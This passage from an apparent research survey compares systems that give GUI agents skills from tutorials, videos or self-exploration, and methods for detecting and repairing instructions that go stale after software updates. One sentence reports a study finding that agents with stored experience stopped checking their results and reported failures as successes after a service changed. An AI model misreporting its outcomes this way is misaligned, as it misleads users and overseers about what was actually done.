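The 33.9% baseline for Qwen3-VL-8B comes from the model's own technical report, so differences in set-up could explain part of its gain. A smaller test on 120 OSWorld tasks is more convincing because Xie and colleagues ran every condition themselves, three times each. The model scored 40.0% with no notes, 42.3% with notes made only from the subtitles, 47.5% when GUIDE also used the video frames, and 49.1% when it added OmniParser's list of controls. Most of the useful information in these videos was therefore on the screen rather than in the narration.

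The WindowsAgentArena results need more caution. Xie and colleagues give scores for six categories of task. In every category, the score without videos is about 83% of the score with them for Agent S3, and about 72% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Separate measurements would hardly ever produce such constant ratios. The category scores without videos were probably calculated from the overall score, so they are no evidence that GUIDE helped with every kind of Windows task.

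Qwen3-VL-8B scored 32.0% on OSWorld when given the unprocessed sequence of steps from the same videos, almost eight points lower than with the divided notes. This agrees with the MMG2Skill result that raw guides barely helped agents until a model converted them.

#### Costs and wrong videos

GUIDE found at least one video for 299 of 361 OSWorld tasks (82.8%). The agent worked without notes on the rest. Model calls cost about two cents per task for the search and 25 cents for each video, or $115 for the whole benchmark. These figures exclude the cost of running OmniParser and the speech recogniser locally.

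A cheaper model may be good enough to write the notes. On 50 tasks, Seed-1.8 scored 51.8% with notes by Qwen3-VL-8B and 53.8% with notes by GPT-5.1, a difference of one task. For a video with a complicated interface, the notes cost about one cent with Qwen3-VL-8B and about 30 cents with GPT-5.1.

The notes also slowed the agent from 9.5 to 11.6 seconds per step. That adds about half a minute over 16 steps, while the notes saved only about one step on successful tasks. Finding and processing one video also takes about 35 model calls before the agent's first action. Preparing the notes in advance would make more sense for tasks that users repeat.

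A video on a related topic can be worse than no video. In one GIMP task, the agent needed a CMYK colour profile, and the video showed someone downloading one in a web browser, so the notes made from it described browser tabs and an address bar. The agent opened Chrome and spent all 50 steps there, despite an instruction in its prompt to check the notes against the screen.

### Trying out a tutorial and exploring what it omits

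A video or manual covers only what its author chose to demonstrate. TutorialGUI, the system Fu and colleagues used to compare skills with and without images, tries out the written procedures in the application and then looks for related operations the tutorial leaves out.

A model first reads the official tutorials and extracts two kinds of guidance. Skills describe procedures, including what must be true beforehand, which values the agent must supply and what result to expect. Knowledge Cards hold background facts. For example, a card for the astronomy program Celestia states that the space station's orbit changes unpredictably, so stored orbit data go out of date.

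In the next stage, Replay, an agent carries out each procedure in the installed application and fills in missing steps. The model that planned the actions then checks the result against the screenshots. TutorialGUI drops any procedure that fails three times. For each one that works, it saves the successful steps and a picture of the final screen.

Exploration then starts from a working skill and looks in three directions. In ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules, one skill sets a molecule's surface style to Solid:

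- **Forward:** operations that use the result, such as making the solid surface transparent.
- **Backward:** operations that prepare for the skill, such as loading a molecule.
- **Lateral:** neighbouring options, such as the Dot style.

Each new procedure must pass Replay before it joins the library, where it can serve as a starting point for further exploration. Exploration of an application stops when the process can find no more procedures that work.

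#### Which stage helps

The table shows GPT-5.5's success rate on the same 169 scientific tasks as the image comparison. The last three columns all include the Knowledge Cards.

| Application | No guidance | Cards alone | Procedures from tutorials | After Replay | After exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAlgebra | 12.9% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 59.1% | 80.7% |
| ChimeraX | 44.8% | 65.5% | 49.4% | 57.5% | 86.2% |
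| GRASS GIS | 12.8% | 31.4% | 6.9% | 8.8% | 49.0% |
| Lean 4 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Celestia | 20.2% | 20.2% | 17.2% | 25.3% | 34.3% |
| TeXstudio | 25.0% | 25.0% | 20.8% | 25.0% | 31.3% |
| Average | 19.9% | 32.4% | 25.9% | 29.9% | 48.2% |

Adding untested procedures to the cards lowered the average from 32.4% to 25.9%. Most of the loss was in GRASS GIS, a mapping program, and in ChimeraX. Even adding procedures that had passed Replay left the average slightly below that of the cards alone. A working procedure may still distract the agent if it does something other than what the task requires, and the first library may have had too few skills to include a better match.

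Exploration increased the library from 467 working skills to 997 and raised the average by 18 points, so coverage seems to have mattered more than correcting the tutorial's procedures. The gain was small in Lean 4, a tool for writing mathematical proofs, where knowing the interface isn't enough to prove a theorem.

These applications were unfamiliar to the models, but TutorialGUI had explored each one before the test. The results show how much preparation can help in a little-known application, but not that skills learned in one application transfer to another.

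The benefit also depended on the model using the library. TutorialGUI's full version outscored MMG2Skill by 23 points with GPT-5.5 and 10 points with Qwen3.8-Max, but by only 2 points with Kimi-K2.5.

Building the six libraries took about 104 million tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes) for the first round of Replay and an estimated 19 million for exploration. The exploration estimate looks low because it implies 36,000 tokens per new skill, compared with 222,000 per skill from the tutorials, although both kinds had to pass Replay. A budget for exploration should allow for more tokens than the estimate.

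### Exploring with no manual

In *OSExpert*, an agent learns to use an application without a tutorial by exploring its controls and writing its own skills.

The agent explores the application by depth-first search. It lists the main menus and panels, then puts them on a stack, a list from which it always takes the newest item. For example, if it opens the Insert menu and finds Table and Image, it adds both to the top of the stack and explores them before returning to the other main menus.

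After each action, a model compares the screens before and after and decides what happened:

- **More to explore:** a menu or panel opened, and its options go on the stack.
- **Finished:** the agent completed a function, such as inserting a table, and saves the steps as a unit skill.
- **Error:** the plan or the click was wrong, so the agent gets feedback and tries again, up to a limit of four retries. If it still fails, it records the failure.

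Breadth-first search would open all the main menus before going deeper into any of them. Depth-first search produces its first useful skills sooner, which matters if the developer stops the search early.

To return to an item on the stack, the program restarts the application and repeats the actions that led there. Exploring a path $M$ steps deep therefore means repeating

$$0 + 1 + \cdots + (M-1) = \frac{M(M-1)}{2}$$

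earlier actions, or ten for a path of five steps. Those repeats need no new decisions, so the main expense is the model calls at each new screen. The total number of screens grows roughly in proportion to $N \times M$, where $N$ is the number of functions.

#### Building longer skills

Once it has the unit skills, the agent proposes longer tasks that combine them and adds the working combinations to its library. A small language model then learns to write the full plan for a task in one go from descriptions of the skills. A second model still looks at the screen before each action. If the plan fails, the agent goes back to planning one step at a time, with the relevant skills in its context.

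Some actions, such as tracing the outline of an object in GIMP, need finer control than a menu path provides. The developers wrote a small set of methods by hand for these actions. One gets the outline's coordinates from an image-segmentation tool and clicks along them. The agent saves such a method as a skill only if it works during exploration.

#### OSExpert-Eval

The developers also wrote OSExpert-Eval, a test with 113 tasks and a limit of 30 steps. It includes long workflows, tasks that need precise mouse control, and two unusual interfaces, Tableau (a data-visualisation program) and MiniWord (a text editor with an unfamiliar layout, built for the test).

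| Task group | Tasks | Qwen3-VL-8B | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | OSExpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long workflows, GIMP | 6 | 0% | 6% | 33% |
| Long workflows, LibreOffice | 24 | 0% | 8% | 31% |
| Tableau | 20 | 0% | 3% | 25% |
| MiniWord | 30 | 0% | 2% | 37% |
| Precise control, GIMP | 14 | 7% | 0% | 28% |
| Precise control, LibreOffice | 19 | 10% | 10% | 26% |
| Average weighted by tasks | 113 | 3% | 5% | 30% |

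OSExpert uses Qwen3-VL-8B to carry out tasks, so the first results column is its baseline. The scores in the last column come from exploration with GPT-5, but they were almost the same when Qwen3-VL-8B explored by itself. OSExpert had already explored Tableau and MiniWord, which were new to the baseline agents. As with TutorialGUI, the gain measures how much it helps to prepare in a particular application.

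The gain almost disappeared on the easier tasks of the original OSWorld. Across GIMP and the three LibreOffice programs, the success rates correspond to 54 of 143 tasks without the learned skills and 57 with them.

OSExpert saves time mostly by giving up early. If a task matches a recorded failure, the agent stops and reports an error. On the long LibreOffice tasks, it averaged 29 seconds with this rule and 91 without it when Qwen3-VL-8B had done the exploring. Practised people took 25 seconds, and Qwen3-VL-8B without skills took 136. Stopping early saves a user from waiting for a hopeless run, but it doesn't make successful runs as fast as a person's.

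Exploration with GPT-5 cost about $20 to $50 per application. It covered 415 screens in MiniWord, 721 in GIMP and 210 in LibreOffice Writer. In GIMP and LibreOffice, the developers limited it to the menus and tools most relevant to the later tasks, which helped the agent on the test and cost less than a full exploration would. The developers say applications with hundreds of tools or frequent version changes remain difficult.

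### Whether the stored knowledge matches the installed version

The four systems differ in whether their stored knowledge comes from the version the agent will use.

| System | What it stores | Source | From the version the agent will use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSkills | Text and several screenshots | Public recordings | Not checked |
| GUIDE | Text | YouTube videos | Not checked |
| TutorialGUI | Text and one screenshot per skill | Tutorials, then the installed application | Yes, after Replay |
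| OSExpert | Text and actions | The installed application | Yes |

MMSkills is the most exposed to changes in an application's appearance, because it stores pictures and none of its five construction steps compares the recorded version of the application with the installed one. The agent may notice a difference when it compares a picture with the live screen, but it then has to decide whether the picture is outdated or the wrong window is open. GUIDE stores no pictures or coordinates, so a moved button does less harm, but its planning notes can still contain a step that no longer exists.

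TutorialGUI can start from a tutorial for another version of a program without keeping that version's screenshots. For instance, the test machines had KAlgebra 21.12.3, but the system read KDE's manual for a newer generation of the program. It saved each procedure only after replaying it successfully in the installed version, and it took the saved picture from that run. VisualSkill combines pictures from a manual with pictures from the running application.

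Someone who can run the application in a disposable test environment could take the steps from any source, such as a video or recording, carry them out in the installed version, and keep the new screenshots. The test copy should have the same language, theme and window size as the user's, because these also change how a screen looks.

None of the four studies measures how much a matching picture helps. A researcher could test this by choosing a skill whose steps work in two releases and giving the agent the same text with a final screenshot from either the right release or the wrong one. Adding a text-only condition would show whether an outdated picture is still better than none.

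## Detecting and repairing outdated instructions

An agent with guidance from an older version of an application can do worse than an agent with no guidance. In *REBASE*, Wu, Huang and Zhao (2026) measured this on two real releases of each of nine Android apps. Their agent ran a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and its guidance was recorded paths, which are sequences of actions saved from earlier runs. On the newer releases, the agent succeeded in 47.7% of runs with no recorded paths, 37.6% with paths from the older releases, and about 93% with paths from the newer releases.

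The old paths lowered success in all nine apps. If the old paths made no difference, all nine results would be in the same direction only about once in 256 tests. The average loss ranged from 8.4 points for updates that moved controls to 12.7 points for updates that added a dialog or a permission prompt, although each type of update covers only a few apps.

An ordinary update would probably do less harm than the ones tested, because Wu and colleagues skipped releases until they found one that changed something along a recorded path. But their test measures the effect of outdated instructions on real releases, which neither TimeWarp's rebuilt websites nor MAGE's mismatched manuals could do.

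Many of the failures were silent. In 62.2% of executions, the agent still found something to act on at a step the update had broken, and it noticed the mismatch only three steps later. *Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026) describes 13 similar cases from seven open-source and two commercial apps, in which a stored description of a control no longer led to the right target after an update. The cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

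### Checking each step before and after the action

Wu and colleagues built a system, also called REBASE, that checks every recorded step twice. For each step it stores a fingerprint of the control, made up of its role, its label, its position and a code for the two elements that enclose it. Before acting, the agent looks for a matching element on the current screen. After acting, it compares the new screen with the one it recorded on the old version. In symbols, the result for step $k$ is

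$$\nu_k = \mathbb{1}[f_k \simeq S_k] \times \mathbb{1}[S_{k+1} \simeq S^{*}_{k+1}]$$

where $f_k$ is the stored fingerprint, $S_k$ is the current screen, $S_{k+1}$ is the screen after the action and $S^{*}_{k+1}$ is the recorded screen. Each bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the step passes only if both match. The role and the enclosing elements have to be identical, but the label and position may differ slightly. Two screens match if at least half of their elements do.

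Suppose a notes app has a Save button in the top right corner. In the old version, tapping it saves the note and returns to the list of notes. In the new version, tapping the same button opens a folder picker, and the app saves the note only when the user picks a folder.

1. Before acting, the agent finds a button with the recorded role, label, position and enclosing elements. The first check passes.
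2. The agent taps the button.
3. The recorded screen had ten elements: a search box, a New button and eight notes. The current screen shows folder names, and none of the ten is there. The second check fails, so $\nu_k = 1 \times 0 = 0$.

The agent stops after one wrong action. Without the second check, it might continue with the next recorded action. If that action was to go back, the box would close without saving the note.

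The second check comes too late to prevent harm from the action itself. REBASE accepts a new label if no more than about a fifth of its characters have changed. "Delete note" and "Delete notes" differ by one character in twelve, so a button that now deletes every note could pass the first check. A developer should require an exact match, or a person's approval, for any step that the agent can't undo.

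Neither check needs a model, because the software only compares stored elements with the current accessibility tree. A server can also do some of the checking in advance by installing each new release on a virtual phone, replaying the stored paths and preparing repairs for the steps that fail. This worked for 86.7% of the paths. The rest needed a login, a payment or something particular to the user's phone.

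When Wu and colleagues removed the checks on the phone but kept the rest of the system, the success rate fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the number of outdated steps the agent carried out rose from 0.1 to 3.7 per run. The success rate alone does not reflect most of the checks' benefit, because many of those steps did no lasting harm in the test but could on a real account.

### How much information a repair needs

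When a check fails and no repair is ready, the phone requests one from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model in the cloud. It sends a small amount of evidence first and adds more only if the model can't repair the step.

| Evidence | Failing steps repaired | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the expected control | 27.4% | Very small |
| Differences between the old and new accessibility trees around the control | 79.1% | 8.0 KB |
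| Screenshot | About 88.5% | 298 KB |

Between the last two stages, the phone sends a low-resolution crop of the area around the control. When Wu and colleagues tested each kind of evidence separately, they repaired about as many steps with the crop as with the full screenshot.

The list of differences, or diff, is useful because an update usually changes only a few elements near the broken one. For example, the diff might show that a button called Done has replaced Save. A screenshot also contains the new button, but the model has to work out what changed. The server tests each proposed repair on its virtual phone before sending it back.

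The typical repair sends about 8 KB. The fingerprint is enough for 27.4% of failing steps and the diff for another 51.7%, so the median repair ends with the diff. The average is higher because a few repairs need a screenshot. If $b_j$ is the size of the evidence at stage $j$ and $r_j$ is the share of failures repaired by the end of that stage, the expected amount of data is

$$b_0 + (1-r_0)\,b_1 + (1-r_1)\,b_2 + (1-r_2)\,b_3$$

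Leaving out the fingerprint and the crop, whose sizes Wu and colleagues don't give, this comes to

$$0.726 \times 8.0 + 0.115 \times 298 \approx 40 \text{ KB}$$

The average in the full test was lower. The phones sent 2.5 KB per run over 675 runs and reported 74 failures, or about 23 KB per failure. Sending a screenshot every time used 14 times as much data.

Wu and colleagues also report a 708-fold reduction, but that figure compares REBASE with a system that hands the rest of the task to the cloud model and sends it screenshots throughout. The factor of 14 is the better estimate of what the staged evidence saves.

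### What REBASE achieved

| Method | Success rate | Data sent per run | Cloud model calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model does the whole task | 97.5% | 3,826 KB | 12.6 |
| REBASE | 93.8% | 2.5 KB | 0.2 |
| Cloud model takes over after a mismatch | 92.9% | 2,912 KB | 9.6 |
| Phone records a new path after a failure | 69.3% | 0 | 0 |
| No recorded paths | 47.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Old paths without repair | 37.6% | 0 | 0 |

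REBASE did about as well as paths recorded on the new release, with a difference of 0.4 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 3.0). The task succeeded from the first run after the update in 83.7% of cases. Success was lower on the three apps whose new release the server couldn't obtain in advance (88.0%) than on the other six (96.7%).

The cloud model completed 97.5% of the runs without any recorded paths. Recorded paths therefore do little to raise a strong model's success rate on these tasks, and the reason to use them is to save data and model calls. The test doesn't show whether outdated paths would mislead a strong model as they misled the small one.

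REBASE's repair is a short series of recorded actions, which the phone replays. When Wu and colleagues replaced these actions with written advice, success fell to 80.4%, because the small model was less reliable at interpreting advice than at replaying actions. A stronger model may not show the same drop.

The test covers five tasks in each of nine open-source apps, and the updates broke only 42 distinct steps. The repair rates for each kind of evidence come from just six of the apps. Every screen with a failure had an accessibility tree, but many desktop programs draw some of their own controls. For those controls, the diff could be empty, and REBASE would have to go straight from the fingerprint to a crop. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested REBASE on desktop agents.

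### Keeping a written fallback for each step

*SKILL.nb* describes a system for web tasks that stores several descriptions of the same step, from the most exact to the most general. Each skill is a notebook, a file that mixes text with code the agent can run. A step in it can have five parts:

- the intent, such as "open the project's commit history"
- a written procedure for doing it
- code that carries it out
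- a check to run before the step
- a check to run after it

The agent runs the first check and tries to repair any mismatch. It then runs the code. If the result fails the second check, the agent tries the written procedure, and if that fails too, it works from the intent alone. Once a quarter of the steps have needed repair or failed, it makes a new plan for the rest of the task.

The checks are based on what the browser shows. For example, a skill for creating a merge request in GitLab (a proposal to add changes to a project) includes a check that the agent has reached the right form. The web address must contain the path for a new request, and the page must show the heading "New merge request" and the fields for the two branches.

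The control that opens a project's commit history shows why more than one fallback is useful:

| GitLab version | Control that opens the commit history |
|---|---|
| 15.7 | A link in the project summary, labelled "48 Commits" in the example |
| 16.11 | A separate History button, with no fixed identifier in the page's code |
| 18.9 | A History button in a different position, with a fixed identifier |

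Code written for 15.7 might look for the link by its style name and find nothing on 16.11. The written procedure could also fail if it tells the agent to click the number of commits in the project summary. But the intent is still valid, and a model that reads the page can find the History button. The same check works for all three attempts because a list of commits should appear whichever control the agent used.

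#### Reusing old skills on newer versions of GitLab

The developers tested this on 180 GitLab tasks. The system built its skills on version 15.7, and the developers then upgraded GitLab to 16.11 and 18.9 without changing the project data. Before every task on a newer version, they restored the 15.7 skills so that nothing the agent learned on one task could carry over to the next. For comparison, they also ran the tasks on each version with no starting skills.

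The two other systems in the test, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, put text from past runs into the model's prompt as advice. All three systems used the same model, GPT-5.3 Codex.

| System and GitLab version | Starting with nothing | With material from 15.7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.nb, 16.11 | 61.7% | 60.0% | −1.7 points |
| SKILL.nb, 18.9 | 61.1% | 61.7% | +0.6 points |
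| ReasoningBank, 16.11 | 51.7% | 41.1% | −10.6 points |
| ReasoningBank, 18.9 | 50.0% | 38.9% | −11.1 points |
| Agent Workflow Memory, 16.11 | 48.3% | 33.9% | −14.4 points |
| Agent Workflow Memory, 18.9 | 48.9% | 34.4% | −14.4 points |

SKILL.nb completed three fewer tasks on 16.11 and one more on 18.9. If one task in five changed outcome between the two conditions, the 95% margin of error would be about 6.5 points. The old skills could therefore have hurt or helped SKILL.nb somewhat, but the drops for the other two systems are too large to be due to chance.

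The developers found from the logs that the other systems' notes often referred to details of the old pages, such as identifiers for particular buttons. All three systems did better on the new versions of GitLab than on 15.7 when they started without notes, so the new versions were not inherently harder.

It is less certain that the old skills were useful. An agent that started with no skills could apparently build them from one task to the next, while the agent with old skills could not. The similar scores might mean that the old skills helped as much as new ones, or that neither helped much. A third group with no skills and no learning would show which is true.

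The fallback is a plausible reason for SKILL.nb's advantage, but the GitLab test didn't isolate its effect. In a separate test on 258 difficult web tasks, the full system succeeded 38.4% of the time. Success fell to 31.0% with code and no fallback, 33.3% with text and no code, and 32.6% without the checks. The websites in this test did not change version, so the results are better evidence that the parts help in general than that they help after an update.

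The agents in both tests controlled the browser through Playwright, which works with the page's code. An agent that has only screenshots would need other ways to run the steps and checks.

#### When repairs become too frequent

Repairing the same code after every update can cost more than leaving the step as text. SKILL.nb counts the accepted repairs to each step. When the count reaches a limit, it removes the code and keeps the written procedure. To decide whether to retire a whole skill, it calculates

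$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\left(1, \frac{c_i}{c_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, $c_i$ is the number of tokens spent on repairs to step $i$, and $c_{\text{ref}}$ is the cost of the most expensive repair in earlier logs. In a skill with four steps, a single step that keeps breaking can raise $\rho$ to 0.25 at most. With a retirement limit of 0.5, the skill would survive and only that step would lose its code.

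The system learns from past repairs what limits to set on turning steps into code. On the 258 tasks, fixed limits that made this easy lowered success from 32.0% to 27.1% over three rounds, while the learned limits reached 38.3%. A step that has worked only a few times may not be ready to become code.

### Separate memories for controls and procedures

Sun and colleagues divide version drift into two types, and their system, MAGNET, has a separate memory for each. For appearance drift, the element memory pairs a description of what a control does with small pictures of it, so the entry for opening an app could hold both the Twitter bird and the X icon. For workflow drift, the procedure memory stores the steps for a kind of task, with blanks for details such as the name of an app, and can hold several routes to the same goal.

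In MAGNET, a planning model searches the procedure memory and divides the task into subtasks. A second model then searches the element memory for pictures of the control it needs. After a successful run, MAGNET adds the new steps and pictures to the memories.

Both memories can return old entries along with new ones, so MAGNET ranks them partly by how much the agent has used them:

$$R = e^{-g/n}$$

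Here $n$ is the number of times MAGNET has retrieved the entry, and $g$ measures how much other use the memory has had since MAGNET last retrieved it. An entry with 20 retrievals and a gap of 10 scores $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61, while an entry with one retrieval and the same gap scores almost zero.

This could be a problem just after an update, when the most popular procedure may no longer work. MAGNET also weighs an entry's creation date, which favours the new procedure. But neither popularity nor age shows whether the steps still work, so a system like this would benefit from checks such as REBASE's.

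Using Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an older open model, MAGNET completed 42.62% of the phone tasks in AndroidWorld. Agent-S, which also has a memory, completed 40.98%, and M3A completed 32.78%. These percentages fit a set of 122 tasks, so MAGNET completed about two more tasks than Agent-S and 12 more than M3A.

Sun and colleagues measured each memory's contribution on recorded phone tasks. On one set, the model chose the right action in 59.7% of steps with no memory, 60.2% with the element memory, 62.3% with the procedure memory and 62.8% with both. They say the element memory had little effect because it mostly helps with icons the model doesn't already know, which were rare in these tasks. Most updates may also introduce few unfamiliar icons, but the element memory could help more in an application with its own unusual icons.

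In a test of how the memories adapt, the agent started on AndroidWorld with memories from a different collection of phone tasks and scored 31.1%. After three rounds of adding what it had learned, it scored 41.0%. By then, only 26% of the procedures and 18% of the pictures it retrieved came from the original collection.

The new material displaced the old, but the agent was repeating the same tasks, so some of the gain probably came from practice. None of these tests compares two versions of the same app. MAGNET's division helps organise guidance, but the evidence that it helps with updates is indirect.

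### Checking a saved action before replaying it

*MobiAgent* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler check to speed up a phone agent. When the agent first taps a control, the system saves the control's position and contents. Before replaying the tap in a later task, the system reads the same area of the screen again. If the contents have changed, it discards the saved action and asks the model what to do.

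The system replayed 30% to 60% of actions when users spread their requests evenly across tasks. The share rose to 60% to 85% when most requests were for a few popular tasks. More than 99% of the replayed actions were correct.

The tests did not include an app update, so the 99% figure doesn't show how well the check detects one. A button that moves will fail the check even if it works as before, which triggers an extra model call but does no harm. The check will miss a button that looks the same but does something new, like the Save button in the notes app. The system can detect the unexpected screen afterwards and prompt the model to recover, usually by going back.

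### When nothing announces the change

REBASE works from known app updates, but many web services change without notice. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) studies a related problem, in which changes to an application's data make the agent's notes wrong. For example, an agent might save a friend's payment details after looking up a phone number. If the number later passes to someone else, the agent could send money to a stranger.

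They ran each of 700 tasks six times in simulated apps. In one group, the data changed after the third run. In a control group, it stayed the same. An agent that reused its notes without checking them had these success rates:

| Group | Runs 1 to 3 | Runs 4 to 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data changed | 78.4% | 18.4% | −60.0 points |
| Data unchanged | 78.6% | 83.4% | +4.8 points |

Judging by the control group, the agent would have improved by 4.8 points with practice, so the effect of the change is $-60.0 - 4.8 = -64.8$ points.

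After the change, an agent without notes succeeded 68.9% of the time. An agent that had notes and checked the facts behind each one, such as who now owns a phone number, succeeded only slightly more often, at 70.6%, but each success cost about a quarter less. Checking also prevented serious mistakes. The agent that trusted its notes acted on the wrong person or item in 143 of 849 runs, while the agent that checked them did so once.

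Deleting notes after a set time was less effective than checking and repairing them. In a smaller test with 49 tasks, the success rate after the change was 69.6% with a short expiry time and 89.1% with checking and repair. Expiry also cost nearly twice as much per success, because the agent kept solving tasks again when nothing had changed.

Ren and Zhang chose changes that made the old answer wrong and wrote most of the checks by hand for known types of task. Their agents used the apps through programmatic interfaces, so checking a fact would take more work for an agent that has to open several screens. The 64.8-point drop is not an estimate of how a redesigned menu would affect performance.

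*Experience Rot* (2026) is closer to the problem of changed instructions, because its small artificial services differ in one detail of how agents must use them. Agents with successful experience stopped checking their results and reported failures as successes after the change. Checking the stored result reliably solved this but required extra model calls. Version labels and pointers to the documentation did not reliably solve it. Recording a skill's version still helps agents find the right guidance, but it can't replace checking that the step worked.

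### Choosing what to do with each step

An update rarely makes every step in a skill wrong, so the agent can decide what to do with each step separately. The choices below combine methods from these studies, but no single study tested all of them. The examples use the earlier instruction to open the Review tab and click New Comment.

| What the agent finds | What to do | Example after an update |
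|---|---|---|
| The control matches and the expected screen follows | Reuse the step | New Comment is still on the Review tab and opens an empty comment box |
| The control has moved or looks different, but is on the current screen | Relocate the control and keep the step | New Comment is at the other end of the Review tab |
| The control isn't on the screen, or the wrong screen follows | Fall back to the written intent | New Comment is on the Insert tab |
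| The function no longer exists, or repairs keep failing | Discard the step | The new version has no comments |

The agent must check the result after relocating a control or falling back, because it may have chosen a similar control that does something else. Before falling back, it should also undo any wrong action it has taken.

An agent should replace an outdated instruction only after the new one has worked in the installed version of the software, because its first guess after an update could also be wrong. In *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which skills prepared by people raised the success rate by 16.2 points, while skills that agents wrote themselves lowered it by 1.3.

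Whether it is worth keeping doubtful guidance depends on how often it is right and how soon the agent notices when it is wrong. Let $S$ be the number of actions needed without guidance, $R$ the number needed with correct guidance, $V$ the cost of checking it and $W$ the number of actions wasted when it is wrong. If $p$ is the chance that the guidance is right, using it saves actions on average when

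$$p > \frac{V + W}{S + W - R}$$

Suppose the agent needs ten actions without guidance and four with correct guidance. If a check takes the equivalent of one action and catches every error before the agent acts, the guidance is worth trying when its chance of being right is above 1/6, or 17%. If there is no check and the agent notices the error after three wasted actions, as in the REBASE test, the chance has to be above 3/9, or 33%. If the agent also needs three actions to undo the mistake, the chance has to be above 6/12, or 50%. This calculation counts only actions, so it doesn't apply to a step that could send a payment or delete a file.

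If a run fails, it is worth repeating the task without the guidance before discarding that guidance. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) points out that when an error matches an old procedure, the procedure may have caused it, but the match doesn't prove that it did. The agent might have made the same mistake without the procedure.

A step discarded for the new version should remain available to people who still use the old one. REBASE stores each repair under the version it applies to, and SKILL.nb keeps its retired skills so developers can restore them.
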